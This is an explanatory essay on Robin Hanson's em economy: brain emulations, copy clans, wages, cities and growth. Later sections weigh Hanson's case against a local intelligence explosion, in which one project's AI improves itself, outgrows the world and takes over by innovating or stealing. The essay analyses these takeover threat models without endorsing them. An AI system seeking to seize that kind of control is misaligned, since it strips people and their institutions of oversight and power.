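# Robin Hanson's em economy as a future with no single controller

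## Brain emulations, clans and singletons

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a society of brain emulations, which he calls "ems". An em is a computer model of one human brain, close enough to the original that it can hold a conversation and do a job. Hanson supposes that such models become cheap within about a century, then uses standard economics, with some physics and sociology, to work out how they would live. In his scenario, ems do nearly all the paid work and mostly live in a few very large cities, while biological humans live off their investments. Firms, city-states and groups of copied ems compete, and no single power rules them all. Other writers on the long-term future, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have thought it more likely that one power will end up in control.

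### What an em is

Hanson compares making an em to moving old software to a new computer. Someone has a program that runs only on an obsolete computer and wants to use it on a new one. A programmer could watch the program run, guess how it works, and write a replacement. Or she could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the program on it unchanged. Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that someone who writes an emulator need not understand the program at all. Designing an AI from scratch is like writing the replacement, while making an em is like writing the emulator, because the builders have to know how each kind of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not why billions of such cells together produce a person who understands contract law.

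Building an em takes three technologies. The builders need fast, cheap, highly parallel computers. They need brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail to record each cell's features and connections. They also need a model of every type of brain cell that gives the cell's output and change of internal state for any input. They then fit the scan to the cell models, connect the models as the cells were connected in the original brain, and run the result. In an interview after the book came out, Hanson told Horgan that none of the three technologies was good enough yet, but that all of them probably would be within roughly a century.

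Hanson expects the transition to ems to depend on which technology is ready last. If it is cheap computers, the transition would be broad and people would see it coming. If it is brain scans, people would still see it coming, but it would be narrow. If it is cell models, it would be narrow and a surprise. A narrow start, in which few parties have working ems, would presumably suit anyone who hoped to rule the em world.

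The definition concerns only behaviour. Hanson mostly leaves aside whether an em feels anything, because he thinks the social effects would be much the same either way. A good enough model has to act as if it feels, and many people will then believe that it does. An em would have the memories, habits and desires of the person whose brain was scanned.

Hanson's scenario depends on two further assumptions. The first is that engineers can run and copy an em and make a limited number of small adjustments to it, but cannot extract the part that handles music or merge two ems into one. Without these limits, engineers might soon turn ems into other kinds of minds, which would be harder to analyze with economics and psychology. The second is that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability. If other AI reached human level first, there might be little work left for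 ems.

### Copies, clans, spurs and speeds

Most of what is strange about the em world follows from copying. In his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, which uses the older word "uploads" for ems, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an em. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would wake up with all of her memories and skills, but the original would keep the possessions, the spouse and the job. The two would then have different experiences and become less alike. She might well agree if she thinks the copy could earn enough as a lawyer to find its life worth living, perhaps even after repaying a loan for its own hardware. For the same reason, she would keep agreeing to more copies until the pay for contract law had dropped to the least she would work for. By then many other lawyers would have lost their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers would be copies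 of her, even if only a few people thought this way.

A clan is all the em copies descended from one scanned human. Hanson expects competition to be so strong that the thousand or so most productive clans earn most of the wages, with each clan known by a single name, such as "John". In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk to the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Hanson (2012) described walking into a meeting and finding George there. Everybody knows George's history and tastes, although nobody has met this copy of him, which is one of trillions.

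In Hanson's account, ems would trust their clans more than people now trust their families, so the clan would often raise money, bargain over pay and be legally responsible for what its members do. It is less clear whether this makes a clan a single power. In 1994 Hanson thought that some families of copies might be very loyal and that others might fight all the time. In his book, clans take some trouble to keep their members from arguing or competing with one another, which would hardly be necessary if copies agreed by nature. A clan whose members did act as one would be a very large political actor, and it could grow as fast as it could buy hardware.

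Many copies would be spurs, which an em makes for a short task and which then end or retire to a slow speed. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy, on tasks that often take about an hour of subjective time. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they would have learned from the job is lost. In his 2012 talk, he describes a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does two hours of plumbing, and then all but one of them end. The remaining copy remembers an easy life with a two-hour working day, although together the copies have done 2,000 hours of plumbing that day and only 22 hours of anything else.

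Most people would say the other 999 die. Hanson thinks ems would come to see this as time they have chosen not to remember, and in the 1994 essay he compared it to forgetting a party because one was too drunk. He expects this view to spread more through selection than persuasion. People who can take it would accept profitable copying that others refuse, and after enough rounds of copying most ems would descend from them.

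An em's speed can also be chosen, and Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. A kilo-em, which he takes to be typical, runs at a thousand times human speed and experiences a year in under nine clock hours. A milli-em runs at a thousandth of human speed. Running that slowly costs so little that even an em that can no longer compete for work could afford a long retirement.

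Two ems can share a virtual room only if signals pass between them in less time than they take to react, so faster ems have to live closer together. For kilo-ems, which run about a thousand times faster than humans, the limit is about 15 kilometres. This is one reason Hanson places most ems in a few dense cities.

A manager who runs faster can also oversee more people. In the talk, Hanson imagined a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates, then replaced the 21 people at the top with a single em running 21 times as fast, who would spend far less of his time in meetings. He concluded that firms could grow larger than they do now. Governments could presumably do the same, and Hanson grants in the book that strong central rulers are more feasible among ems than among humans.

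### One power or many

The usual word for a world under one power is "singleton", Bostrom's term. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with just one decision-making agency at the top. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

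A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, so a singleton need not be a machine. A superintelligent AI would count if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also lists a "transcending upload", an uploaded human mind that is enhanced to superintelligence and then comes to dominate the world. He also allows for a singleton without an ordinary government, such as a moral code that everyone follows because everyone else enforces it.

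A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform. Bostrom notes that it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. An em world full of rival clans, firms and cities could still be a singleton if some authority above them could stop any of them from taking over.

Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth was more likely than not to form a singleton eventually. He pointed to the long growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond, and to technologies such as better surveillance that might make central control easier, though he thought cryptography could work against it. The em era that Hanson describes lasts a year or two by the clock, even if it feels like millennia to the ems. It could pass with many separate powers without proving Bostrom wrong, because he claimed only that a singleton was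 likely eventually.

*Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, describes a multipolar outcome as one in which no single agent takes over the world, and names Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that such outcomes are more likely. To predict what a singleton would do, one mostly needs to know what it wants, but with many powers one also needs to know how they would bargain, trade and fight. Economists study such questions, which may be part of the reason an economist wrote the most detailed account of a multipolar world.

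The route to a singleton that Hanson has argued about most is a local intelligence explosion, or "foom", in which one small project's AI improves itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Hanson thinks a local explosion is quite unlikely, whether or not ems come first.

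### Hanson's writings on ems

By the time the book appeared, Hanson had been writing about ems for more than twenty years. He published the 1994 essay in *Extropy*, a futurist magazine, after nine years in AI research had left him with the impression that intelligence is very hard to design. The essay already describes copying, the loans that pay for it, and the selection of those most willing to be copied. On 30 September 1998 he announced *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, a mathematical model of how growth and wages might change once machines could replace human workers. A version of the paper titled *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents uploads and ordinary AI as the two routes to such machines.

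In 2008 Hanson debated the local intelligence explosion at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected one, on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. The 2012 talk outlined the em society that *The Age of Em* later described in more detail. The book came out in hardback in June 2016, and a revised paperback followed in June 2018 with four new sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations.

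Hanson started from a competitive market with little regulation because economists predict best in that setting, and he said in the talk that he was not ruling out concentrations of power. He has separate arguments for doubting that any one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Some critics expect one AI project to leave everybody else behind, and some think that ems themselves could unite under one ruler. Others accept that the competition would continue but fear where it would lead.

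The disagreement over whether a single controller would emerge no longer depends on ems. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) divides futures with advanced AI of any kind into those in which one system controls everything and those in which many systems of roughly equal power persist, at least for a long time. It adds that until recently most discussion assumed a single winner. In Hanson's version, the question is whether a clan, firm, city or perhaps an AI built by one of them could gain the powers that Bostrom listed, or whether a world of ems would keep many centres of power.

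## How Hanson's em economy works

Hanson's economy differs from today's mainly in how quickly somebody can add a worker. A human lawyer takes about 25 years to raise and train, so lawyers' pay can stay high long after they become scarce. An em lawyer is a file, so somebody with a spare computer and her agreement can copy her the same day. In his 1994 essay, Hanson reasoned that the number of ems could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, because a new copy needs no childhood or schooling. Low pay, huge clans and very fast growth follow from this, at least if ems keep competing.

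### Wages

Copying an em is profitable as long as the new copy would earn more than it costs to run. Each copy pushes down the price of that kind of labour, so copying continues until pay is only a little above cost, as with the contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay. In an interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson said that the wage for a job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work.

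As an example with invented numbers, suppose that hardware, energy and cooling cost $1 for every hour an em experiences. An em's speed doesn't change this figure, because an em that runs twice as fast costs twice as much per clock hour but experiences twice as many hours. A thousand human contract lawyers earn $50 an hour, and every further thousand lawyers lowers the wage by $1. The first em lawyer earns about $49 an hour after costs, so others follow. With 25,000 lawyers at work, the wage is $26, and a new copy still earns $25 an hour more than it costs to run. If training the first em lawyer cost $5 million and each copy works for 1,000 hours, spreading that cost over nearly 50,000 copies adds about 10 cents an hour. If it takes another 15 cents an hour to attract anyone to such a crowded trade, the copying stops when the wage reaches $1.25 and 49,750 lawyers are at work, long after the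 human lawyers have left.

Economists call this a Malthusian wage, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that pay falls to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Hanson attaches two conditions to the argument in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on the economics website Econlib. Enough ems must be willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and ems must not have organized to avoid competing with each other. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, since a handful of willing people can supply any number of copies. It is harder to be sure that ems would not organize.

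Talent earns little extra pay because the most gifted em is as easy to copy as any other. Pay covers the cost of training for a job but does not reward rare ability. Firms that now hire few lawyers and many janitors because lawyers are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Wages become more equal, but wealth may remain unequal.

Hanson estimates that once developers have scanned 1,000 people whose ems compete for jobs, and have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the example, that means at most about $4 an hour. The number of scans presumably matters because pay in a trade depends on how good the second-best em is. If the best em lawyer does three times as much work per hour as the next best, her clan can charge nearly three times as much per hour before a client gains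 by switching. A gap that large should be rare with a thousand people to choose from and a thousand ways to adjust each of them.

An em paid four times its running costs would need to work only one hour in four. *Book review*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, criticized *The Age of Em* for leaving it unclear whether typical pay would be 1% or 50% above subsistence. A commenter, apparently Hanson, conceded the point and guessed 10%, with some variation between ems. At 10%, an em could take off less than one hour in ten.

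For an em, subsistence means computer hardware, energy, cooling, space and communication lines, most of which get cheaper. Wages therefore keep falling through the em era, according to the *Variations* chapter of Hanson's book, but an hour's wage still pays for an hour of existence. Because labour is cheap, firms use more workers and fewer tools, and Hanson expects wages to make up a growing share of world income even though each worker earns very little. Owning an em as a slave would bring in hardly any profit, because a free em would do the same work for little more than the cost of its hardware.

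Governments could keep wages up by limiting the copying of ems. Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and surveillance that is hard to manage. A city that acted alone would presumably lose work to its neighbours.

### Clans and firms

The best plumber in the world can fix only so many pipes, and less able plumbers fix the rest. Copying removes this limit, since the em best suited to a job can fill every vacancy. About 1,000 clans can therefore earn most of the wages. Hanson thinks their members would be about as elite relative to people today as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists are. Each member is poor, but a clan with a billion members has a very large income. Big clans also benefit because ems know them well and discriminate against clans they seldom meet.

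The figure of 1,000 is rough. In 1994 Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost all the jobs if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an em, or if hardware was so cheap that the earliest ems ran very fast and gained a lot of experience before anyone else was scanned. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he spoke of the best few hundred humans.

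Clans do much of what banks, unions and families do now. An investor who pays for a new copy needs assurance that it will repay, and in 1994 Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse any em whose fellow copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the whole family at once. In the book's *Introduction*, clans regulate how their members behave to limit their legal liability and protect their reputation. An employer who has already hired a million Johns has a good idea what the next one will be like, so if one John is dishonest, all the others could lose work. Clans also buy goods in bulk, and advise members from the recorded lives of copies who faced the same choices.

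A clan's size depends partly on the work it does. In a passage from the book, quoted by Caplan in another Econlib post, Hanson points out that a clan must have at least as many members as its share of a labour market multiplied by the number of workers in that market. A clan that does a fifth of the work in a trade with ten billion workers therefore has at least two billion members. Large clans would tend to serve mass markets, and small ones would survive in niches.

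Caplan doubts that there would be clans. He argues that if investors can choose anyone to copy, they will choose humble, docile workaholics, and that these ems would belong to their human owners' teams and own nothing. The wage argument mostly still holds in that case, because an owner who rents out a copyable worker faces the same competition as a free clan. But the humans who owned the most popular ems would then take the profits and make the decisions. Hanson replied to a reader under Econlib's list of Caplan's objections that control isn't always so easy, and that shareholders today have limited control over public firms.

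Hanson expects firms to be larger than today's, with higher market shares and lower markups (the amount by which price exceeds cost). One reason is that managers run faster and so can oversee more people. Another is that firms can trust their workers more, because clans buy stakes in the firms where their members work. The members then gain when the firm does well and have less reason to game its evaluations. A successful firm can also expand by copying its best teams whole, which lets it displace weaker rivals much faster than it could by recruiting strangers. Finally, ems are poor and care more about cost than novelty, so there is less product variety and there are fewer niches for small firms.

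Hanson's em firms have higher market shares but lower markups, whereas a firm with most of a market can usually charge more. Presumably they can't because their customers are well-informed clans that buy in bulk and compare prices, and because a cheaper rival could copy its own staff and take over the orders within days. The threat of losing orders keeps markups low only if such a rival exists or could appear quickly.

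### A few crowded cities

Cities grow until the harms of crowding cancel the gains. Hanson's article *Brain emulation economies* (2015) gives figures for both. Doubling a city's population today tends to raise productivity per person by 10%. A city twice the size also has 21% more patents and needs 11% less road per person, but it has 12% more crime and 34% higher costs from traffic congestion.

When those costs fall, people move to bigger places. In the farming era, most people lived in the smallest settlements, and towns of any one size had about a quarter fewer people in total than towns half as big. In rich countries now, about as many people live in cities of any one size as in cities twice as big.

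Most em meetings would be virtual, so the travel congestion that limits cities today would almost disappear. Well-run computers can also be very secure against theft and infection. Hanson concludes that most ems might live in a few huge, dense cities, or perhaps in just one. Nations and cities would then be much the same thing.

Caplan objected that telecommuting has done little to change cities so far, and that a virtual being has fewer reasons than a human to live near anyone. In the second point he overlooks signal delay, which makes distance matter more to a fast em than to a human on a video call. Signal delay also limits how large a city can grow if its ems keep running at the same speed, and Hanson expects typical em speeds to fall slowly as cities spread.

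The main problem in building an em city is removing heat. In Hanson's account, cooling pipes take up about half of the city's volume. He puts faster ems and interconnected work near the centre, although the very fastest ems are often on the outskirts. Because the use of each block affects its neighbours, the city might auction space and utilities, letting bidders bid on whole combinations of sites and services. The first cities to welcome ems would have an advantage over later ones. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, reports that Hanson expects cold seaside places to do well and thinks the first em city might be in Norway.

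Cities this large are hard to reconcile with a world of many powers. If most ems lived in one city, whoever governed it would govern most of the world's workers, and Hanson's reasoning about congestion gives no particular reason to expect five cities, or two, rather than one.

### How fast the economy grows

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Factories could build machines much faster than that, but machines need people to run them, and the number of skilled workers rises slowly. In a common textbook formula, doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 26%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Ems make it possible to double both, because factories can make the hardware for new workers as fast as they make anything else. Growth then comes mainly from adding machines and workers, and less from innovation.

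Growth is then limited by how fast factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson starts from 3D printers that could make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need 33 days. He infers from this that present manufacturing could reproduce itself within a few weeks to a few months. He also extends the pattern of past growth modes, such as farming and industry, and gets a doubling time of one week to one month. He uses one month for the rest of the book.

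An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year and about 17 million times larger after two. Its energy use could hardly grow that fast. People now use roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Earth receives only about 8,500 times that much sunlight, so energy use that doubled monthly would exceed it in the fourteenth month. Hanson does expect ems to get much more computing out of each unit of energy, but efficiency would have to improve very quickly for the economy to keep doubling every month.

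Caplan called the growth forecast the book's craziest claim. He pointed to zoning, scarce natural resources and any task that ems turn out to do badly, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Later work on automation puts the likely figure between Caplan's and Hanson's. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* uses data on what American industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double in about a year, or about two years if a moderate share of output goes to consumption. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* puts the copying time at about a year with current physical technology and all mental work automated. It forecasts doubling times of days or weeks only at a late stage, when very small machines can build things.

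Energy equipment has to reproduce itself too. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day. The panel needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it, and this limits how fast an economy running on such panels can grow, however cheap everything else becomes.

Actual factories are much slower. *How fast could robot production scale up*, from the research group Epoch AI, found that robot production doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of high-precision gears currently caps humanoid robot production at around 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output. These factories have human staff, human customers and ordinary planning rules, so their pace doesn't refute a forecast about ems, but it does show how much the example of a printer that copies itself in a week leaves out. *Explosive growth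 from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concludes that very fast growth is plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted while questions about regulation and physical bottlenecks remain open.

A doubling time of a month therefore looks too short for anything like present methods, though Hanson's ems might arrive decades from now with better ones. The wage argument still works with slower doubling, as long as hardware for new ems arrives faster than demand for their work grows. Hanson's em era lasts a year or two because it takes about ten doublings or somewhat more. With a doubling each year, it would last a decade or longer, which would give humans and their governments much more time to respond.

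### What happens to ordinary humans

Humans quickly lose their wages. People and ordinary machines are so different that each is better at some jobs. But in the MIT interview, Hanson argued that ems are close substitutes for humans, so an em that is better value than a human in one job is probably better value in most. The main exception is direct service to other humans.

At the start, humans own all the land, shares, bonds and patents from which the em economy grows, and they can live on the returns. In another Econlib post, Caplan reported that he and Hanson both expect humans, on average, to stay well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to keep running. But Hanson warns that a person with no assets, charity or government support would likely starve, and he advises people to move their wealth out of their own earning power and into a wide range of investments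 before the em economy begins.

Human wealth would grow fast but still become a small part of the total because, Hanson argues, humans invest less well than ems and spend more of what their investments earn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans begin with all the wealth, that total wealth doubles every month, and that human wealth doubles every two months. After two years, humans would be 4,096 times as rich but own 1/4,096 of the total.

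Humans can keep even that only if ems respect their property. Hanson compares humans to retirees, whom workers today rarely rob, partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial system that everybody relies on. Ems would have retirees of their own to protect. Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in one human year, so if each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the risk would come to about 40% a year. His calculation assumes that the risk in each generation is independent. If the risk depends mostly on lasting conditions, such as whether humans and ems share courts and banks, it wouldn't add up this way, but it could also be much higher than 0.5% from the start.

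### How many competitors are left

In *Variations*, Hanson also expects the top few clans slowly to gain a larger share of jobs and capital as the em economy grows. He expects this because new tweaks will help some clans more than others, employers will learn which clans are best at which work, and luck will make some clans richer.

In an earlier blog post, *The future of inequality*, Hanson imagined most ems belonging to a few hundred clans and living in a handful of cities. He guessed that no clan, firm, city or nation would hold more than a third of its respective total, and wrote that even great concentration is "consistent with robust competition" in a vast world. His evidence came from 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods in the United States. In most of the product categories where the pattern was clear, a few big firms held most of the market, and he expected a few clans to dominate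 each occupation in the same way. But the largest share in those data was 75%, so his limit of a third does not come from them.

The number of rival clans needed to bring wages down to cost depends on how they compete. In the contract lawyer example, ignoring training costs, a single clan with no rivals would make the most money by limiting itself to 25,000 copies and charging $26 an hour. Two equally good clans that undercut each other on price would drive pay down to $1 an hour, the cost of the hardware. Hanson's wage formula seems to assume something like this price competition, since it requires only two productive ems to compete.

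Two clans might be more cautious than that. If each clan decides how many copies to supply while taking the others' numbers as given, which economists call Cournot competition, pay settles at about $17.70 with two clans and about $5.50 with ten. It takes 16 clans to bring pay under $4, Hanson's factor of four. These figures come from the invented demand for lawyers and would differ in another trade. Open agreements between clans would keep pay higher still. In 1994, Hanson suggested that some families of copies might centralize decisions about copying to control prices, and he noted that his argument needed enough willing ems that they could not conspire to keep wages up.

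Wages depend on how many clans compete in each trade, and if a thousand clans each specialize, many trades could have only three or four. Clans from neighbouring trades would limit what those few could charge, because a neighbouring clan could train one em and copy it. But it would have to pay for the training first, knowing that its own arrival would lower the price.

Keeping wages low is also easier than keeping power divided. If three clans each held a third of the world's ems, they might compete hard enough to keep wages near the cost of hardware, but any two of them together would have a majority of ems.

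## Why Hanson doubts that one AI could outgrow the world

A very large clan could gain a majority just by finding an ally, but a small AI project would have to outgrow everybody else, which Hanson thinks very unlikely. In a 2008 post that appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he gave less than a 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10%. Hanson's figure is a judgment based on his reading of the economics of growth and innovation. He also could not recall a small team that had gained sudden power by using its tools to improve its tools.

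### What a small project would have to do

*The Age of Em* has a short passage on the local intelligence explosion, which Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes on his website in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In Hanson's scenario, a small team has one AI system and a tiny share of the world's resources. The team finds a big improvement in the system's architecture, meaning its overall design, not what it knows. The improved system then helps the team find several related improvements. Within days to months, the team and its AI are better than the rest of the world, including all the other AIs, at innovating, stealing, or some mix of the two, and they take over.

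Hanson wrote that the story of one AI outgrowing the world looks "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". The team building the AI would have to find an improvement far larger than any on record. It would have to help with nearly every kind of mental task, because a system that was brilliant only at designing chips would still depend on other people for everything else. The team would also have to keep the improvement secret until rivals no longer had time to copy it.

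Suppose a team starts with a millionth of world output, which today would be a little over $100 million a year. To produce as much as the rest of the world combined, it needs about 20 more doublings than everyone else, since 20 doublings multiply output by about a million. To get there in a month, while everyone else hardly grows, it would have to double its output every day and a half.

Ordinary competitive advantages are much too small for one team to outgrow the world. A team that grew 10% faster than everyone else would need 200 doublings of the world economy to catch up, or 3,000 years at the present pace. In an em economy that doubled every month, catching up would still take nearly 17 years, far longer than Hanson's em era. Even a team that grew twice as fast as the em economy would have only about a thousandth of world output after ten months.

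The result depends heavily on the team's starting share of world output. A team with a thousandth needs about ten extra doublings, while a team with a tenth needs just over three. The arithmetic is a good reason to doubt that a lone genius could outgrow the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a large state could, or a firm that already owns much of the world's computing hardware. It also leaves out theft, since a team that can break into other people's computers gains resources without having to build them and reduces what everyone else has.

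In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson asked what would let one small project outgrow the rest of the world when everyone else is also innovating as well as they can. Better software may make it easier to write still better software, but that helps everyone who has the software. If it helps outsiders nearly as much as the project, the whole world speeds up together. The project could keep its discoveries to itself, but then it would lose the income from selling them, which a small firm normally needs to grow.

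### Large and small innovations

A project could still jump ahead if it found one very large innovation, so a lot depends on the lumpiness of progress, meaning how much of it comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. When progress comes in small steps, rivals already have most of what the leader has.

Hanson thinks innovation has mostly come in small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that studies the future of AI, he mentioned a series that tracks the best locomotive in the world from about 1800 onwards, by speed or energy efficiency. The series has some jumps, but the biggest make up only a small part of the total improvement. He said the general literature on innovation shows the same pattern of many small advances and an occasional bigger one. Big ideas also tend to need many small ideas to go with them before they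 are useful, which spreads out their effect.

He also uses citations to gauge the size of advances, because researchers should cite a bigger advance more often. Relative to the average for a paper's field and year, citations are distributed in nearly the same way across most disciplines. Most papers get few citations, and the most famous ones get a fairly small share of the total. In 2018 Hanson proposed testing his view by checking whether recent citations in machine learning were more unequal than those in other fields, as they should be if its progress had become unusually lumpy. He expected that they would not be.

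Hanson noticed a problem with this test soon after he proposed it. Researchers might cite papers according to how they rank within a field, so the best paper of the year would get about the same share of citations whether it was a small advance or a revolution. Every field would then produce the same curve, however lumpy its progress was. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence, but the curve is so similar across fields that it may not measure lumpiness at all. In the interview, he allowed that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense". The locomotive data are better evidence because they measure performance directly, although they cover only one technology.

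Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed earlier Go programs without learning from human games, as evidence for sudden jumps. Hanson replied that one big advance should change estimates of how often such jumps happen about as much as one big earthquake changes estimates of how often earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. In the AI Impacts interview he accepted that AlphaGo was a "lump", or large advance, but thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. A field can also move very fast in small steps, so rapid progress in AI doesn't by itself count against his view.

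AI Impacts reached a similar view in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. The group found no convincing argument that AI is more likely to make a large jump than technologies in general, which seldom do, but it regards the question as open.

Small steps can still add up to a sudden result. Hanson accepts that nuclear weapons were an unusually big innovation. The first one required many separate advances, which produced no explosion until all of them were in place, and then the yield went from nothing to about 20 kilotons. If general intelligence were like that, a history of many small advances would not rule out a sudden change. Hanson has to reply that intelligence becomes more useful gradually, and this reply relies on a view of what intelligence is.

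### Intelligence as a large collection of skills

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks. He thinks brains and software both do these tasks by combining modules, or parts with particular jobs. A system that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To become much better at everything, it would need better versions of most of them. Hanson thinks this would take more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

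People who expect an explosion often reply that someone who is good at one kind of mental task tends to be good at others, which might mean that there is a single underlying ability to improve. Hanson thinks that shared modules are enough to explain this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain has 100 modules and that how well one of a person's modules works is unrelated to how well the others work. If each task uses 50 modules picked at random, any two tasks will share about 25, and people's scores on the two will have a correlation of about 0.5. An engineer who wanted to raise all of the scores would still have to improve most of the modules one by one.

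In the book, Hanson adds that over 60 years of research, architecture has made only a modest difference to how well AI systems perform, and that proposals for new architectures have become rarer. In 2014 he recalled that as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. This evidence covers AI up to the time he was writing, and part of it comes from his own career. It is weaker evidence about untried designs, which are what people who expect an explosion have in mind.

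If architecture matters little, AI must have been so limited for some other reason, and in the 2008 debate Hanson suggested lack of knowledge. He took this idea from Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s built Eurisko, a program that could improve some of its own methods. Lenat concluded from his work on Eurisko that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. He then started Cyc, a project whose staff entered commonsense knowledge by hand, hoping that the system would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson thought this approach was reasonable, but in the same debate Yudkowsky said he thought Cyc knew nothing about the real world and was hopeless.

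Hanson could be right about the importance of knowledge even if Cyc was the wrong way to get it. But his argument also requires knowledge to be slow and expensive to collect. If a small team's system could learn most of what it needed by reading, the team would not have to repeat the work of the thousands of people who wrote that knowledge down, and the amount of knowledge a mind needs would be a much smaller obstacle.

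In a 2010 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky included in their book, Hanson compares minds to cities. The land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 by one estimate and $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because of how the city is organised. Nobody understands why it works so well. Hanson imagines some clever people who discover a deep theory of cities, design a perfect one, collect trillions from the people who move there, and spend the money on conquering the world. Hardly anybody worries about this, because a city works well when people get thousands of details right, and no single insight could supply them. Hanson thinks the same is true of minds. The analogy will mostly persuade people who already doubt that intelligence has a simple core.

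The book also says that people who expect an explosion often assume that research is vastly underfunded, that a few geniuses produce most of it, and that intelligence is worth far more in research than wages suggest. Under those conditions, an AI somewhat cleverer than everyone else might make enormous gains. Hanson replies that research may be underfunded but not vastly, that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. Some of this rests on published studies, but those studies cover human researchers, who differ from one another much less than a very advanced AI might differ from them.

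All these claims come from a single sentence with fifteen numbered points, most of them without a citation. A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson does cite don't support such strong statements. Muehlhauser agreed, though he considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the local explosion.

Several of the fifteen points are about human evolution, where a small difference in brains between humans and other primates did let humans take over the planet. Hanson thinks they did it mainly by sharing culture, and that culture accumulates only past a threshold. A group's skills stay few and simple if it forgets slightly more than it learns in each generation, but build up for as long as the group lasts if it forgets slightly less. A modest change in the brain could have been enough to cross that threshold, without any brilliant new architecture.

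This answers the claim that human brains must contain some great invention. But it also means that a modest change let one species outgrow all the others, which is roughly what people fear from AI. Hanson thinks the cases differ because chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans had learned, while firms and governments copy each other all the time.

### Leaks, trade and the UberTool

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve each other, and it plans to spend millions improving them in private. It will keep its main improvements off the market and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and say what would convince them that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

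The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve, and he then led a team that built them. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with email, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood very early how computers, the most powerful invention of his century, could be used to improve themselves, and he had skilled people and several years to work on it. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

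Engelbart never said his team could take over the world, but Hanson thinks that if the UberTool plan could work for anyone, it should have worked at least a little for Engelbart. His team doesn't seem to have become dramatically more productive by using its own tools, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights that build up among a large community of makers and users.

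Engelbart is only one case, and his tools helped people work without changing the people themselves, which Yudkowsky thinks is why Engelbart failed. But the example does show that capable people can run a loop in which tools improve tools without getting very far ahead. Anyone who expects an AI to do better has to explain why its loop would be so much stronger.

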